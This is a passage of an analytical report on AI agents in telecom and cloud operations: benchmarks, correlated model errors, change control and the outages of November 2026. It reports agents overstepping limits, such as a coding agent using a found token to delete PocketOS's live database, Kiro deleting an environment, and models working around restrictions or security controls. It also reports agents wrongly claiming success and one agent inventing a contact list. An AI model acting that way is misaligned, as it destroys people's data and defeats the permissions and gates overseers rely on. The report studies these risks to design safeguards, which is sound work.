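Large outages produce many alarms at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce this by injecting about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at any time, and calling on the agent every two minutes. The score gave equal credit for connecting alarms to a fault, locating its cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods, which used fixed rules to group the alarms and a language model for the diagnosis, scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed runbook with no AI model came second with 33.5.

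No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults before they ended. The test was deliberately severe, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues also used cheap models and spent less than $8 a run. One agent completely handled none of the faults when there were 60 and about 17 percent when there were five, although other conditions also differed. Agents can do much better with one fault at a time. In SREGym, an earlier test that Tian and colleagues cite, the best agents repaired up to 78.5 percent of faults.

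None of the agents in SRE-Marathon attempted an operation on the forbidden list, such as deleting the whole system. But up to 35 percent of one agent's interventions reached services unaffected by the fault it was handling. Some methods also left users worse off than doing nothing would have, in the worst case by causing errors or delays in 50 percent more traffic.

In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer and Nokia Bell Labs measured harm one command at a time, by calculating whether the number of broken elements went up or down after each command. They tested ten small models on an emulated network of six computers and one router. The models repaired between 18 and 77 percent of the networks, or 7 to 73 percent excluding those whose fault had no effect. In one part of the analysis, 2,034 commands brought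 the network closer to working and 1,762 made it worse.

The weaker models issued most of the harmful commands, so the near balance is weak evidence about the strongest agents now available. The models that repaired more networks also used a larger share of their commands for inspection. Inspection gave them no new information about which connections worked, because the test supplied that at every step, but it may be a sign of caution.

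Labarta and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's internal signals whether any of its next three commands would do harm. Their best detector missed 9.5 percent of the harmful cases, compared with 15.5 percent for one that used only visible information. But both gave false alarms in about half of the harmless cases, so an operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would lose much of its speed.

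### Harm by agents that finish the job

An agent can complete its task and still do damage, which an ordinary success rate does not show. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed over 95 percent of harmless requests, but only 37.0 percent without causing unintended harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a much lower rate of unwanted side effects. Eleven models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal.

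The two figures probably differ because the tests used different tasks. Both tests deliberately included situations in which an agent could easily overstep, so neither figure estimates how often harm occurs in everyday work. Even in the test with the lower figure, about one successful run in eight had a side effect nobody asked for.

People also cause side effects, and few studies compare them with AI agents on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues cite one from database work, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the faults, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated method.

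### Consistency and teams

A telephone company that approves an agent after a successful trial assumes that the agent will do as well the next time. Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, tested this assumption with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of the question.

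The model got about 3 percent of its answers wrong, but these failures were spread over about 14 percent of the questions, most of which it usually got right. One successful run is therefore limited evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. The gap between average accuracy and the share of questions always answered correctly may be smaller for network commands, since 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

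Having one agent check another's work can backfire. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that, on software and consulting tasks, agents in a team checked less than an agent working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Results improved when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent gave the others a safety specification.

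The three engineers who reviewed Nokia's procedure for Optus also missed the same step. It is not known whether each relied on the others, but naming one person or agent as responsible for a check takes little effort.

### Incidents in live systems

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

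PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the same command deleted both. This was a common-mode failure like those in telephone networks. The latest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

This agent was able to change the live system on its own because it could read a token that gave it access, though nobody had decided to let it do so. An agent's real authority therefore includes everything its credentials allow, regardless of its instructions.

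Amazon disputed the role of AI in a cloud outage. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending failed in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company then required a second person to review access to live systems.

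Both accounts can be true. In the terms used in the FCC's old outage reports, the agent's decision would be the direct cause and the excessive permissions would be the root cause. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. The comparison with manual work is less convincing, because a person with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment.

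*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Public reports of such incidents vary in quality. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the reported incidents with five current models on artificial data. Of 108 replications, 55 supported the original report or at least suggested that it was right. A failed replication does not prove a report wrong, because few reports name the model and version, and some omit product details that the failure depended on. The study recommends keeping credentials for live systems in an account the agent cannot use, and requiring a person's approval for destructive commands. Either measure would probably have saved PocketOS's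 database.

### Proofs that remove faults

AI models can also find software faults before they cause an outage. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

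A proof covers every input within stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tries in a test. A separate program checks each step, so engineers do not have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof. Proofs used to take too much labor for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

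A proof of this kind might have exposed the fault behind the collapse of AT&T's network in 1990. If the usual account is right, the program used pointers that it had not set for the current message. An attempt to prove that the program accessed only the memory it should could have failed on those pointers, without anyone having to imagine two messages arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other. But if the old pointers still led to valid memory, a simple memory proof might have succeeded despite the fault. To catch it, engineers would also have had to specify what the data should contain.

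In 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the settings of its routers, and the routers did what the new settings required, so proofs about programs would not have helped. Engineers can instead build a formal model of a network and calculate what a change to its settings would do. Labarta and colleagues used such a model to score their agents' commands. After 98.2 percent of the commands, the model predicted exactly which computers could reach each other. Their network had a single router and no alternative routes, which made the calculation much easier than it would be for a national carrier.

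## Whether the lessons about cascading failure apply to AI agents

The best-documented telephone collapses involved fixed automation and changes that people had planned. To expect something similar from AI agents, one has to accept four premises:

1. Copies of one model, and even different models, tend to make the same mistakes.
2. Agents read what other agents write, so an error can come back looking like independent confirmation.
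3. Agents act faster than people can step in.
4. Recovery needs skilled people, and access that does not depend on the failed system.

Shared mistakes, false confirmation and speed would make a collapse larger. A lack of skilled people or of access would make it longer.

### Shared mistakes

The telephone record supports a narrow version of the first premise, that machines with the same faulty program fail together when the same trigger reaches them. It only suggests that AI models will misjudge a situation in the same way, because a judgement is not a line of code. Researchers have tested more directly whether models make the same misjudgements.

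*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a carrier that buys agents from several developers gets less protection than it might expect.

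People also make the same mistakes as one another, but perhaps less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *k* such models are worth:

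*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A hundred such models would be worth only about 2.5 votes. Across three sets of questions, the panel never did noticeably better than its best member.

Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from correlations between pairs. The finding rests on only 17 problems.

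Using several versions of a program can reduce failures even when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions failed together much more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131.

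None of these experiments used network alarms, so they do not show how often a carrier's agents would misread the same one.

One objection is that copies of a model do not behave identically. A model chooses its words partly at random, and each agent sees different logs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 for the details the agent entered, such as dates and search terms. On vague requests, the score for details fell to 0.52. Copies therefore differ more in the details than in the general approach.

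*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examined how often a model's wrong answers match. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the same model matched about half the time when the model reasoned before answering, and 30 to 38 percent of the time when it did not. A mathematics problem has endless possible wrong answers, so these rates show that randomness does not make copies of a model independent.

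Different logs should make the copies behave more differently when each region has its own local trouble, but they help less when one misleading source reaches all of them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to its true value. When all the AI traders received the same false commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

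The evidence supports a weaker premise than the original, that copies will often, but not always, misjudge together. That may be enough for a cascade. In the model of the January 1990 failure, a cascade required only a 5 percent chance that a failing switch with 20 neighbours would bring down each of them.

### Errors that come back as confirmation

Telstra's looped clocks are good evidence that machines that get their information from each other can count one error several times. But the clocks followed a fixed voting rule, so they are weaker evidence of what AI agents would do.

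*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Mixing models from different companies did not prevent this. The case is a single anecdote about models that are now old, but it closely resembles what happened to Telstra's clocks.

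*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from debates between agents. Agents were 1.87 times as likely to leave weak evidence unchallenged after they had agreed too early, though this still happened in only 5.4 percent of cases.

Companies have good reasons to let agents share notes. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. The agent logs the cause and fix of every resolved incident and reads the log before each new investigation. Correct entries save time, but a wrong one could lead the agent to the same wrong cause again, and someone who later found two matching entries might take them for independent evidence.

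An agent, unlike a clock, can go back to the original evidence. Tseng and colleagues' agents usually did this when a ticket named the wrong device as the cause. An agent is more likely to do so if its notes separate command output from other agents' conclusions.

### Speed

The telephone record strongly supports the claim that automation can act faster than people can respond. In 1990 a failure crippled AT&T's network in about ten minutes, and in 2024 AT&T Mobility's network disconnected every phone within three minutes. But both networks ran fixed programs, which are much faster than AI agents. In Incident-Arena, agents typically took 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change. That is slow for a telephone switch but fast compared with the staff at Telstra, who took more than four hours to isolate one server.

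The number of agents may matter more than the speed of each. Suppose 100 agents each propose one change every ten minutes, and an engineer needs five minutes to review a change. Reviewing the resulting 600 changes an hour would take 50 engineers working full time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this problem "oversight saturation". Overloaded engineers will probably start approving changes without reading them properly.

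Whether people can step in also depends on what the company allows the agent to do without approval. An agent that must wait for approval cannot act faster than a person can respond, but the wait may prolong a real outage.

### Skilled people and separate access

The telephone evidence is strongest on recovery. Rogers engineers lost remote access to their equipment when the network failed, and T-Mobile's engineers cut off their own tools. AT&T's engineers ended the 1990 collapse by turning off backup links after the standard procedures had failed. These cases directly support the need for skilled operators and for a means of access that doesn't depend on the network.

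They only suggest that agents would make the skills harder to keep, as Bainbridge's argument about automation predicts.

Agents may also depend on the failed system to do the repair. If an agent's model runs in a distant data centre, the agent cannot repair a site that has lost its connection to that data centre. If the agent and the engineers use the same management links, one broken link can prevent both from reaching the site.

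### Misjudgements that no patch removes

After the 1990 collapse, AT&T reproduced the fault in a laboratory, found it in the code and corrected it. If an agent's misjudgement causes an outage, engineers may not be able to do the same, because the agent may act correctly when they rerun it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model that repeated a set of tasks passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, which ran 32 scenarios five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one, and gave mixed results on the other 16.

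The 1990 failure differs from this one partly in degree, since AT&T's fault was also rare and hard to reproduce. But correcting the code removed that fault. A developer who retrains a model or changes its instructions may not know whether a slightly different alarm would bring the misjudgement back. Engineers can still correct the false input or revoke the agent's permission to use a command, and both remedies work even if nobody understands why the agent was wrong.

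Agents also have an advantage over fixed recovery code because they can reason about situations nobody programmed for. In 1990 the switches' processors kept resetting for nine hours because their software had no other response. An agent that watched the whole network might have noticed that the resets were not helping and reduced the traffic instead. At Telstra, an agent might have rejected the year 2006 no matter how many clocks showed it. Nobody has tested agents on either outage, so these remain possibilities.

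### The dispute over agents as first responders

Two engineers argued about this trade-off in August 2026. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wants AI agents to replace the engineers on call to respond to alerts. Tane is building a product to do this, Polylane, and so has a financial interest in the outcome.

Tane argues that companies set their alert thresholds to protect engineers' scarce attention, and so ignore weak signals that later become outages. Agents could investigate thousands of these signals with little human attention, close the false alarms, fix what they can, and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. They could also check each software change for possible harm before it goes live. Tane sees trust as the main obstacle, and says engineers were similarly reluctant a year earlier to let agents write code.

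Tane suggests a cautious first step in which a team gives an agent read-only access, lets it diagnose the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers find something the agent missed. This is a sensible test for common alerts, but it will reveal little about rare failures.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents but regards them as a form of automatic control, which has its own way of failing. Under a principle known as Ashby's law, a controller has to be complex enough to match the range of situations it handles. That complexity might let an agent cope with so many problems, but it also makes the agent hard to predict. Hochstein mentions security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would, such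 as exploiting unknown software flaws to get past security controls.

Tane assumes that agents will call for help when they cannot solve a problem. Hochstein worries that they will try a repair, make things worse, and try again. Engineers who arrive later would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since, and the agents might still be making changes that interfere with the engineers' work.

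Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's cloud service Azure, reports in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) that agents at a major cloud provider resolve over 90 percent of incidents in common categories without human help. This supports Tane, although common categories are where Tane and Hochstein agree most. Results from Incident-Arena support Hochstein, because many agents there wrongly believed they had succeeded, and an agent that believes this will not page anyone.

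In Kuhn's data on telephone outages, software faults caused so little of the lost service that automatic recovery must have worked most of the time, but most of the software outages happened while the software was recovering from another problem.

A high success rate cannot settle the dispute, because rare outages can be so much larger than common ones. Suppose a carrier has 1,000 small incidents a year, each affecting 1,000 customers, and agents fix 900 of them half an hour sooner than people would. That saves

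900 × 1,000 × 30 = 27 million customer-minutes.

The agents would then erase the whole gain if they prolonged one outage for ten million customers by 2.7 minutes, or double it if they shortened that outage by the same amount. The case for agents as first responders therefore depends heavily on how they behave in the rare large outage, where evidence is scarcest.

### One hundred agents and a false alarm

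An invented example shows how mistakes shared by many agents could cause a national outage, and which safeguards would help. A carrier divides its country into 100 regions, in 20 groups of five neighbours. Each region carries about 50 units of traffic and can carry up to 100. Each region has its own agent, and all the agents run the same model. When an agent classifies its region's equipment as failing, it moves all the region's traffic to the least busy neighbour in the group.

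If one agent responds to a false alarm, its neighbour's load rises from 50 to 100 and no calls fail. Then a faulty monitoring feed sends the same false alarm to all 100 regions at once, and every agent believes it. In each group, four agents choose the same neighbour, while that neighbour's own agent sends its traffic to the second least busy region:

| Region | Traffic before | Traffic after | Traffic that fails |
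|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Second least busy | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Each of the other three | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In each group, 100 of the 250 units fail. The country loses 40 percent of its traffic, although all the equipment works and 60 regions are empty.

Traffic can fail even if only some of the agents make the mistake. If each agent had an independent 50 percent chance of treating the alarm as real, an average of 14 percent of the traffic would fail.

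So far this is a common-mode failure. It becomes a cascade if the 20 overloaded regions raise real alarms and their agents move all 200 units to an empty neighbour, which then overloads too. An agent that rechecked the loads might instead divide the traffic among the empty regions and end the outage, which fixed software could do only if somebody had programmed it to.

The damage would be much smaller if the agents chose different neighbours. If each picked one of its four at random, only about 5 percent of the traffic would fail. But copies of a model are bad at choosing differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.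 Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Pairing different models helped, as did telling a model to write a long list and pick from it at random, but people still did better.

Giving each agent a random number from outside the model may not be enough to keep agents from crowding together either. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side earned points. When six of the agents ran a stronger model, they crowded together and did worse than the five weaker ones. When each agent was also given a private random number, few choices followed it and the stronger agents still did worse. This was a small pilot, with no more than three runs of each version. In the carrier's network, ordinary software could pick the neighbour at random after the agent has decided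 to move the traffic.

A rate limit of one move per group every ten minutes would prevent the outage. Applying the same limit to each agent would have no effect, because each of the 100 agents moves its traffic only once. Under the group limit, the first agent fills a neighbour to 100 units and leaves its own region empty. Ten minutes later, the next agent finds the empty region and sends its traffic there. As long as the agents see current loads, no region receives more than it can carry, however long the false alarm lasts. However, if two regions in a group really fail, the second has to wait ten minutes for help.

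Suppose a different model has to approve each move, and it wrongly accepts a fifth of false alarms. If its mistakes were independent across regions, about 20 of the 100 moves would go ahead, mostly in different groups, and 3 to 4 percent of the traffic would fail. But the checker receives the same alarm 100 times. If it gives the same answer every time, it prevents the outage entirely unless it approves all 100 moves, which has a one-in-five chance of happening and would cause the full outage.

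A checker from another developer helps less than one might hope. The chance that two models both accept a false claim, if each accepts a share *p* of them and their errors have a correlation of ρ, is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this correlation from the internal signals of 15 models and found that it averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If *p* is 20 percent, the chance that both models accept the alarm would be 9.8 percent for a pair from the same family, 8.2 percent for a pair from different families, and 4 percent if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different families reduced the measured rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the signals, those pairs did slightly worse than pairs from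 the same family.

A checker that used different evidence would do better. A simple program could place a few test calls through the region and block the move if they all connected. It would reject the false alarm in all 100 regions, unless its results came through the same faulty feed.

Engineers with a manual path into the network cannot prevent the first 40 percent loss, but they can shorten it. They have to stop the agents first, because agents that still receive the alarm may move the traffic again. With a separate management network and one command that withdraws every agent's permissions, engineers might restore the routes in 20 minutes. Without these, their commands would have to pass through the overloaded regions, and the outage could last for hours, as it did at Rogers.

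The manual path is also more useful with the group limit, because in the first ten minutes only 20 regions move their traffic and no calls fail. An engineer who sees the same alarm from every part of the country at once has good reason to suspect the feed and still has time to switch it off.

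## Change control when AI finds, proposes or makes the changes

So far, AI seems to have strained change control mainly by giving people more changes to make. AI models can find security flaws quickly and cheaply. Companies hurry to install patches because attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. When several large American services failed within a week in November 2026, many officials and executives blamed rushed patching.

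### The outages of November 2026

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) collect the first explanations from the companies and agencies. The table adds what Microsoft and the aviation authorities have published since.

| Date | Service | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email and other office services | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy load |
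| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network behind air traffic control | Incompatible equipment, after a circuit upgrade |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Access to accounts, and payments involving other banks | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Applications that pilots use | A technology problem |
| Mid-November | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | A technical issue |
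| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSANet, a network for classified information | None given |

Neither of the two outages with the fullest explanations came from a rushed new security patch. Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a defect in the Windows configuration of certain gateway servers. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, dates the defect to a July update. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the system automatically redistributed traffic. According to Walker, the load overwhelmed servers as they were recovering, much as rerouted calls made the 1990 collapse worse.

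The FAA's outage stopped takeoffs across the country for more than four hours and led to 10,000 to 12,000 cancelled flights, depending on the count. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Recently switching one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, gives the FAA's figure of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

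Brian Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee on 1 December that "a bad installation and a bad configuration" had exposed a design flaw. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the newly installed device, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured. Cisco had said much the same about Optus's routers in 2023.

The government pointed out that 68 similar devices had been installed without trouble. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if one installation in 50 caused such a flood, 68 in a row would still succeed about a quarter of the time (0.98⁶⁸). The work also took place on a Friday afternoon, when a mistake would affect many more flights than in the middle of the night.

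The evidence that hurried patches were to blame is strongest for the banks. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent banking glitches on real-time patching prompted by AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner tied both the bank and NSA outages to botched patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* article in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing.

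None of these accounts identifies a particular patch. Chase's "internal software bug" could have been introduced by a patch the week before or been in the program for years. The NSA's outage is even harder to judge because officials at the time gave neither its cause nor its duration. United's and Apple's explanations are too vague to support any conclusion.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the authorities had looked closely at the outages and found no cyberattack behind them. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was 98 percent certain of this, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Mullin had also suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might have contributed, but no one has published an explanation in which an AI agent made the change.

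### Coincidence or common cause

At a House hearing on 18 November, Clayton called the outages unrelated. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, replied that they were "not coincidences", because everyone was "frantically patching systems" (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*).

Both could be right about the banks. The telephone networks of Washington and Los Angeles were not linked, but they failed on the same day in 1991 because both companies had installed the same patch from their supplier. The common cause in 2026 would be less specific, since different companies may have installed different patches under the same pressure.

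Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, holds roughly this view. He said that AI finds flaws across enormous numbers of systems, and that companies and agencies then feel they must patch them immediately, "often all at once". Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages. His company sells protection against the attacks that make patching urgent, but this limited claim fits the evidence.

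Others disagree about whether companies could have avoided the trouble. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, told Forlini that it was "a failure of implementation". A model finds a flaw in seconds but may not predict what else the repair will break, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation rather than the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance saw the trouble as a necessary phase of repair, like closing a cracked bridge to traffic. Steinhauer hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. That would require companies to remove flaws faster than new code adds them, and AI has also sped up the writing of new code.

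Walker, writing for Axios, took the opposite view, that the outages were probably not connected. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they were cascading failures of a kind known for decades and had nothing to do with AI writing code. Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly six million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

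A simple calculation supports Walker. If five major outages a month occur at random, an average week has about 1.2, and a week with three or more occurs about once every nine weeks. Such a week will attract attention even if the outages have no common cause. In *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, Mathis (2026) quotes a *New York* magazine columnist who also thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", though one likely to become routine.

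Hurried patching therefore probably explains some of the trouble at the banks and perhaps the NSA's outage, but Microsoft's and the FAA's failures had other causes.

### More patches, more outages

Even if November's cluster was mostly chance, more patches will cause more outages unless each patch becomes safer. Suppose one patch in 1,000 breaks something. A company that installs 200 a month has

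200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 outages a month,

or one in five months. A company that installs 5,000 a month has

5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 outages a month.

To have as few outages as the first company, the second company's staff would have to be 25 times as careful, letting through only one bad patch in 25,000. Rushing lets more bad patches through. In BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, the security executive Yuval Itzchakov describes emergency patches that reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. If haste doubles the failure rate, the second company would have ten outages a month.

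The rates in this example are invented, but patching has increased. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Bank of America has assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos exposed.

Microsoft ships many fixes together, however, so a customer makes fewer than 1,200 separate changes. If each fix independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something, an update with 60 fixes will break something 6 percent of the time, and one with 1,200 will do so 70 percent of the time. Bundling reduces the number of outages, because an update with several faulty fixes causes only one outage, but it makes the faulty fixes harder to find. If the customer then rolls back the whole update, this reopens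 every flaw it had fixed.

Leaving a known flaw open is risky too. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that companies and researchers had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. That is 1.4 percent, or about 70 of the 5,000 patches in the example. Suppose the company installs those 70 at once and tests the rest for longer, which catches 80 percent of the bad ones. It would then have

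70 × 1/1,000 + 4,930 × 1/5,000 ≈ 1.1 outages a month,

instead of five. The difficulty is that a list of exploited flaws records attacks that have already begun, and the company cannot know which flaw will be next. Attackers with good AI tools may also exploit a larger share of flaws, and sooner.

Longer testing prevents about four outages a month here, so it is worthwhile unless the delay allows attacks that do more harm than those outages. A bank might reasonably patch sooner, since it can restart a payment system but cannot take back stolen records. A carrier has a stronger reason to test first, because a bad patch might stop emergency calls. But an attacker could stop them too, so a carrier cannot wait indefinitely. DSC skipped its usual four months of tests on the patch that brought down telephone networks in 1991. Four months would now be far too long to test a fix for a flaw that attackers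 are already using.

### The Optus upgrade with an agent

If people cannot keep up with the patches, companies will want agents to install them. Agents seem well suited to the work because they don't get tired and can read the whole procedure every time, but they may not obey it. Pandey and Küpper's models sometimes broke rules that appeared only in their instructions. A gate, meaning software that stops the process until some condition holds, is more dependable than an instruction.

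During Optus's failed upgrade in September 2025, Nokia's staff locked a gateway without diverting its calls, which caused an outage. An AI agent that copied the six earlier upgrades, in which nobody locked a gateway, would have avoided the outage, but one told to isolate equipment when in doubt might have locked the gateway too, as the engineer did out of caution.

The table lists the ten mistakes in order and what a gate could have done about each, assuming that the agent also decides to isolate the gateway.

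| Mistake | Possible gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers missed planning meetings | The owner of each affected system must approve | Partly stopped, since owners can approve without reading |
| The plan did not clearly call for diverting traffic | None, unless somebody has written a rule about it | Survives |
| Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 | Only current procedures will run | Stopped, if somebody has withdrawn the old one |
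| Three reviewers missed the omission | Three approvals, which Nokia already had | Survives |
| Nokia rated the change "no impact" and urgent | Software sets the rating from the inventory | Survives, because the inventory was wrong |
| The inventory listed the firewall as low risk | Software compares the inventory with live traffic | Stopped, if somebody builds the comparison |
| Nokia carried out the wrong procedure | None | Survives |
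| Both companies explained away the alerts | An unexpected alert pauses the work | Stopped |
| Checks missed the rise in failed calls | Test calls to the emergency number must connect | Stopped |
| Optus monitored only a national total | None | Survives, but regional test calls make up for it |

The weak gates rely on the same plans and records that misled people in 2025. An agent given the wrong procedure would have followed it exactly. Three copies of a model reviewing it might have missed the same step the three engineers missed, and software that read the inventory would have rated the firewall low risk.

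Gates that check the live network work better. Blocking the lock command while calls were still arriving at the gateway would have prevented the outage, regardless of the plan. Test calls would not have prevented it, but they could have helped end it quickly. During the outage, 455 emergency calls failed in about 14 hours, or about 33 an hour. If software had unlocked the gateway within 15 minutes in response to failed test calls, about eight emergency calls would have failed at that average rate, and probably fewer because the outage began shortly after midnight.

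Pausing for every unexpected alert also has drawbacks, because somebody has to list the expected alerts beforehand and may misjudge them, as Nokia's engineers did.

### Mistakes that agents add

An agent would also bring problems that Optus did not have. The most likely problem is that reviewers approve changes they cannot check. If only one patch in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 999 times, and neither the reviewer nor the company can tell from that record that the review no longer catches bad patches. A carrier could test its reviewers by planting faulty changes in the queue, blocking them from reaching the network, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

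A reviewer may also read the agent's explanation instead of its commands. If the agent is wrong about the network, its explanation will probably contain the same error, clearly written and consistent with the plan. This is a worse version of Shah's problem because the agent supplies both the change and the reasons for approving it.

Agents may also bypass a gate, as Anthropic's models bypassed restrictions on real websites. A gate protects the network only if the agent's credentials do not allow it to switch the gate off.

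Finally, an agent that works on several exchanges at once could repeat one mistake at all of them before the first customer complains.

### What each step of change control needs

These weaknesses call for changes to all eight steps of change control.

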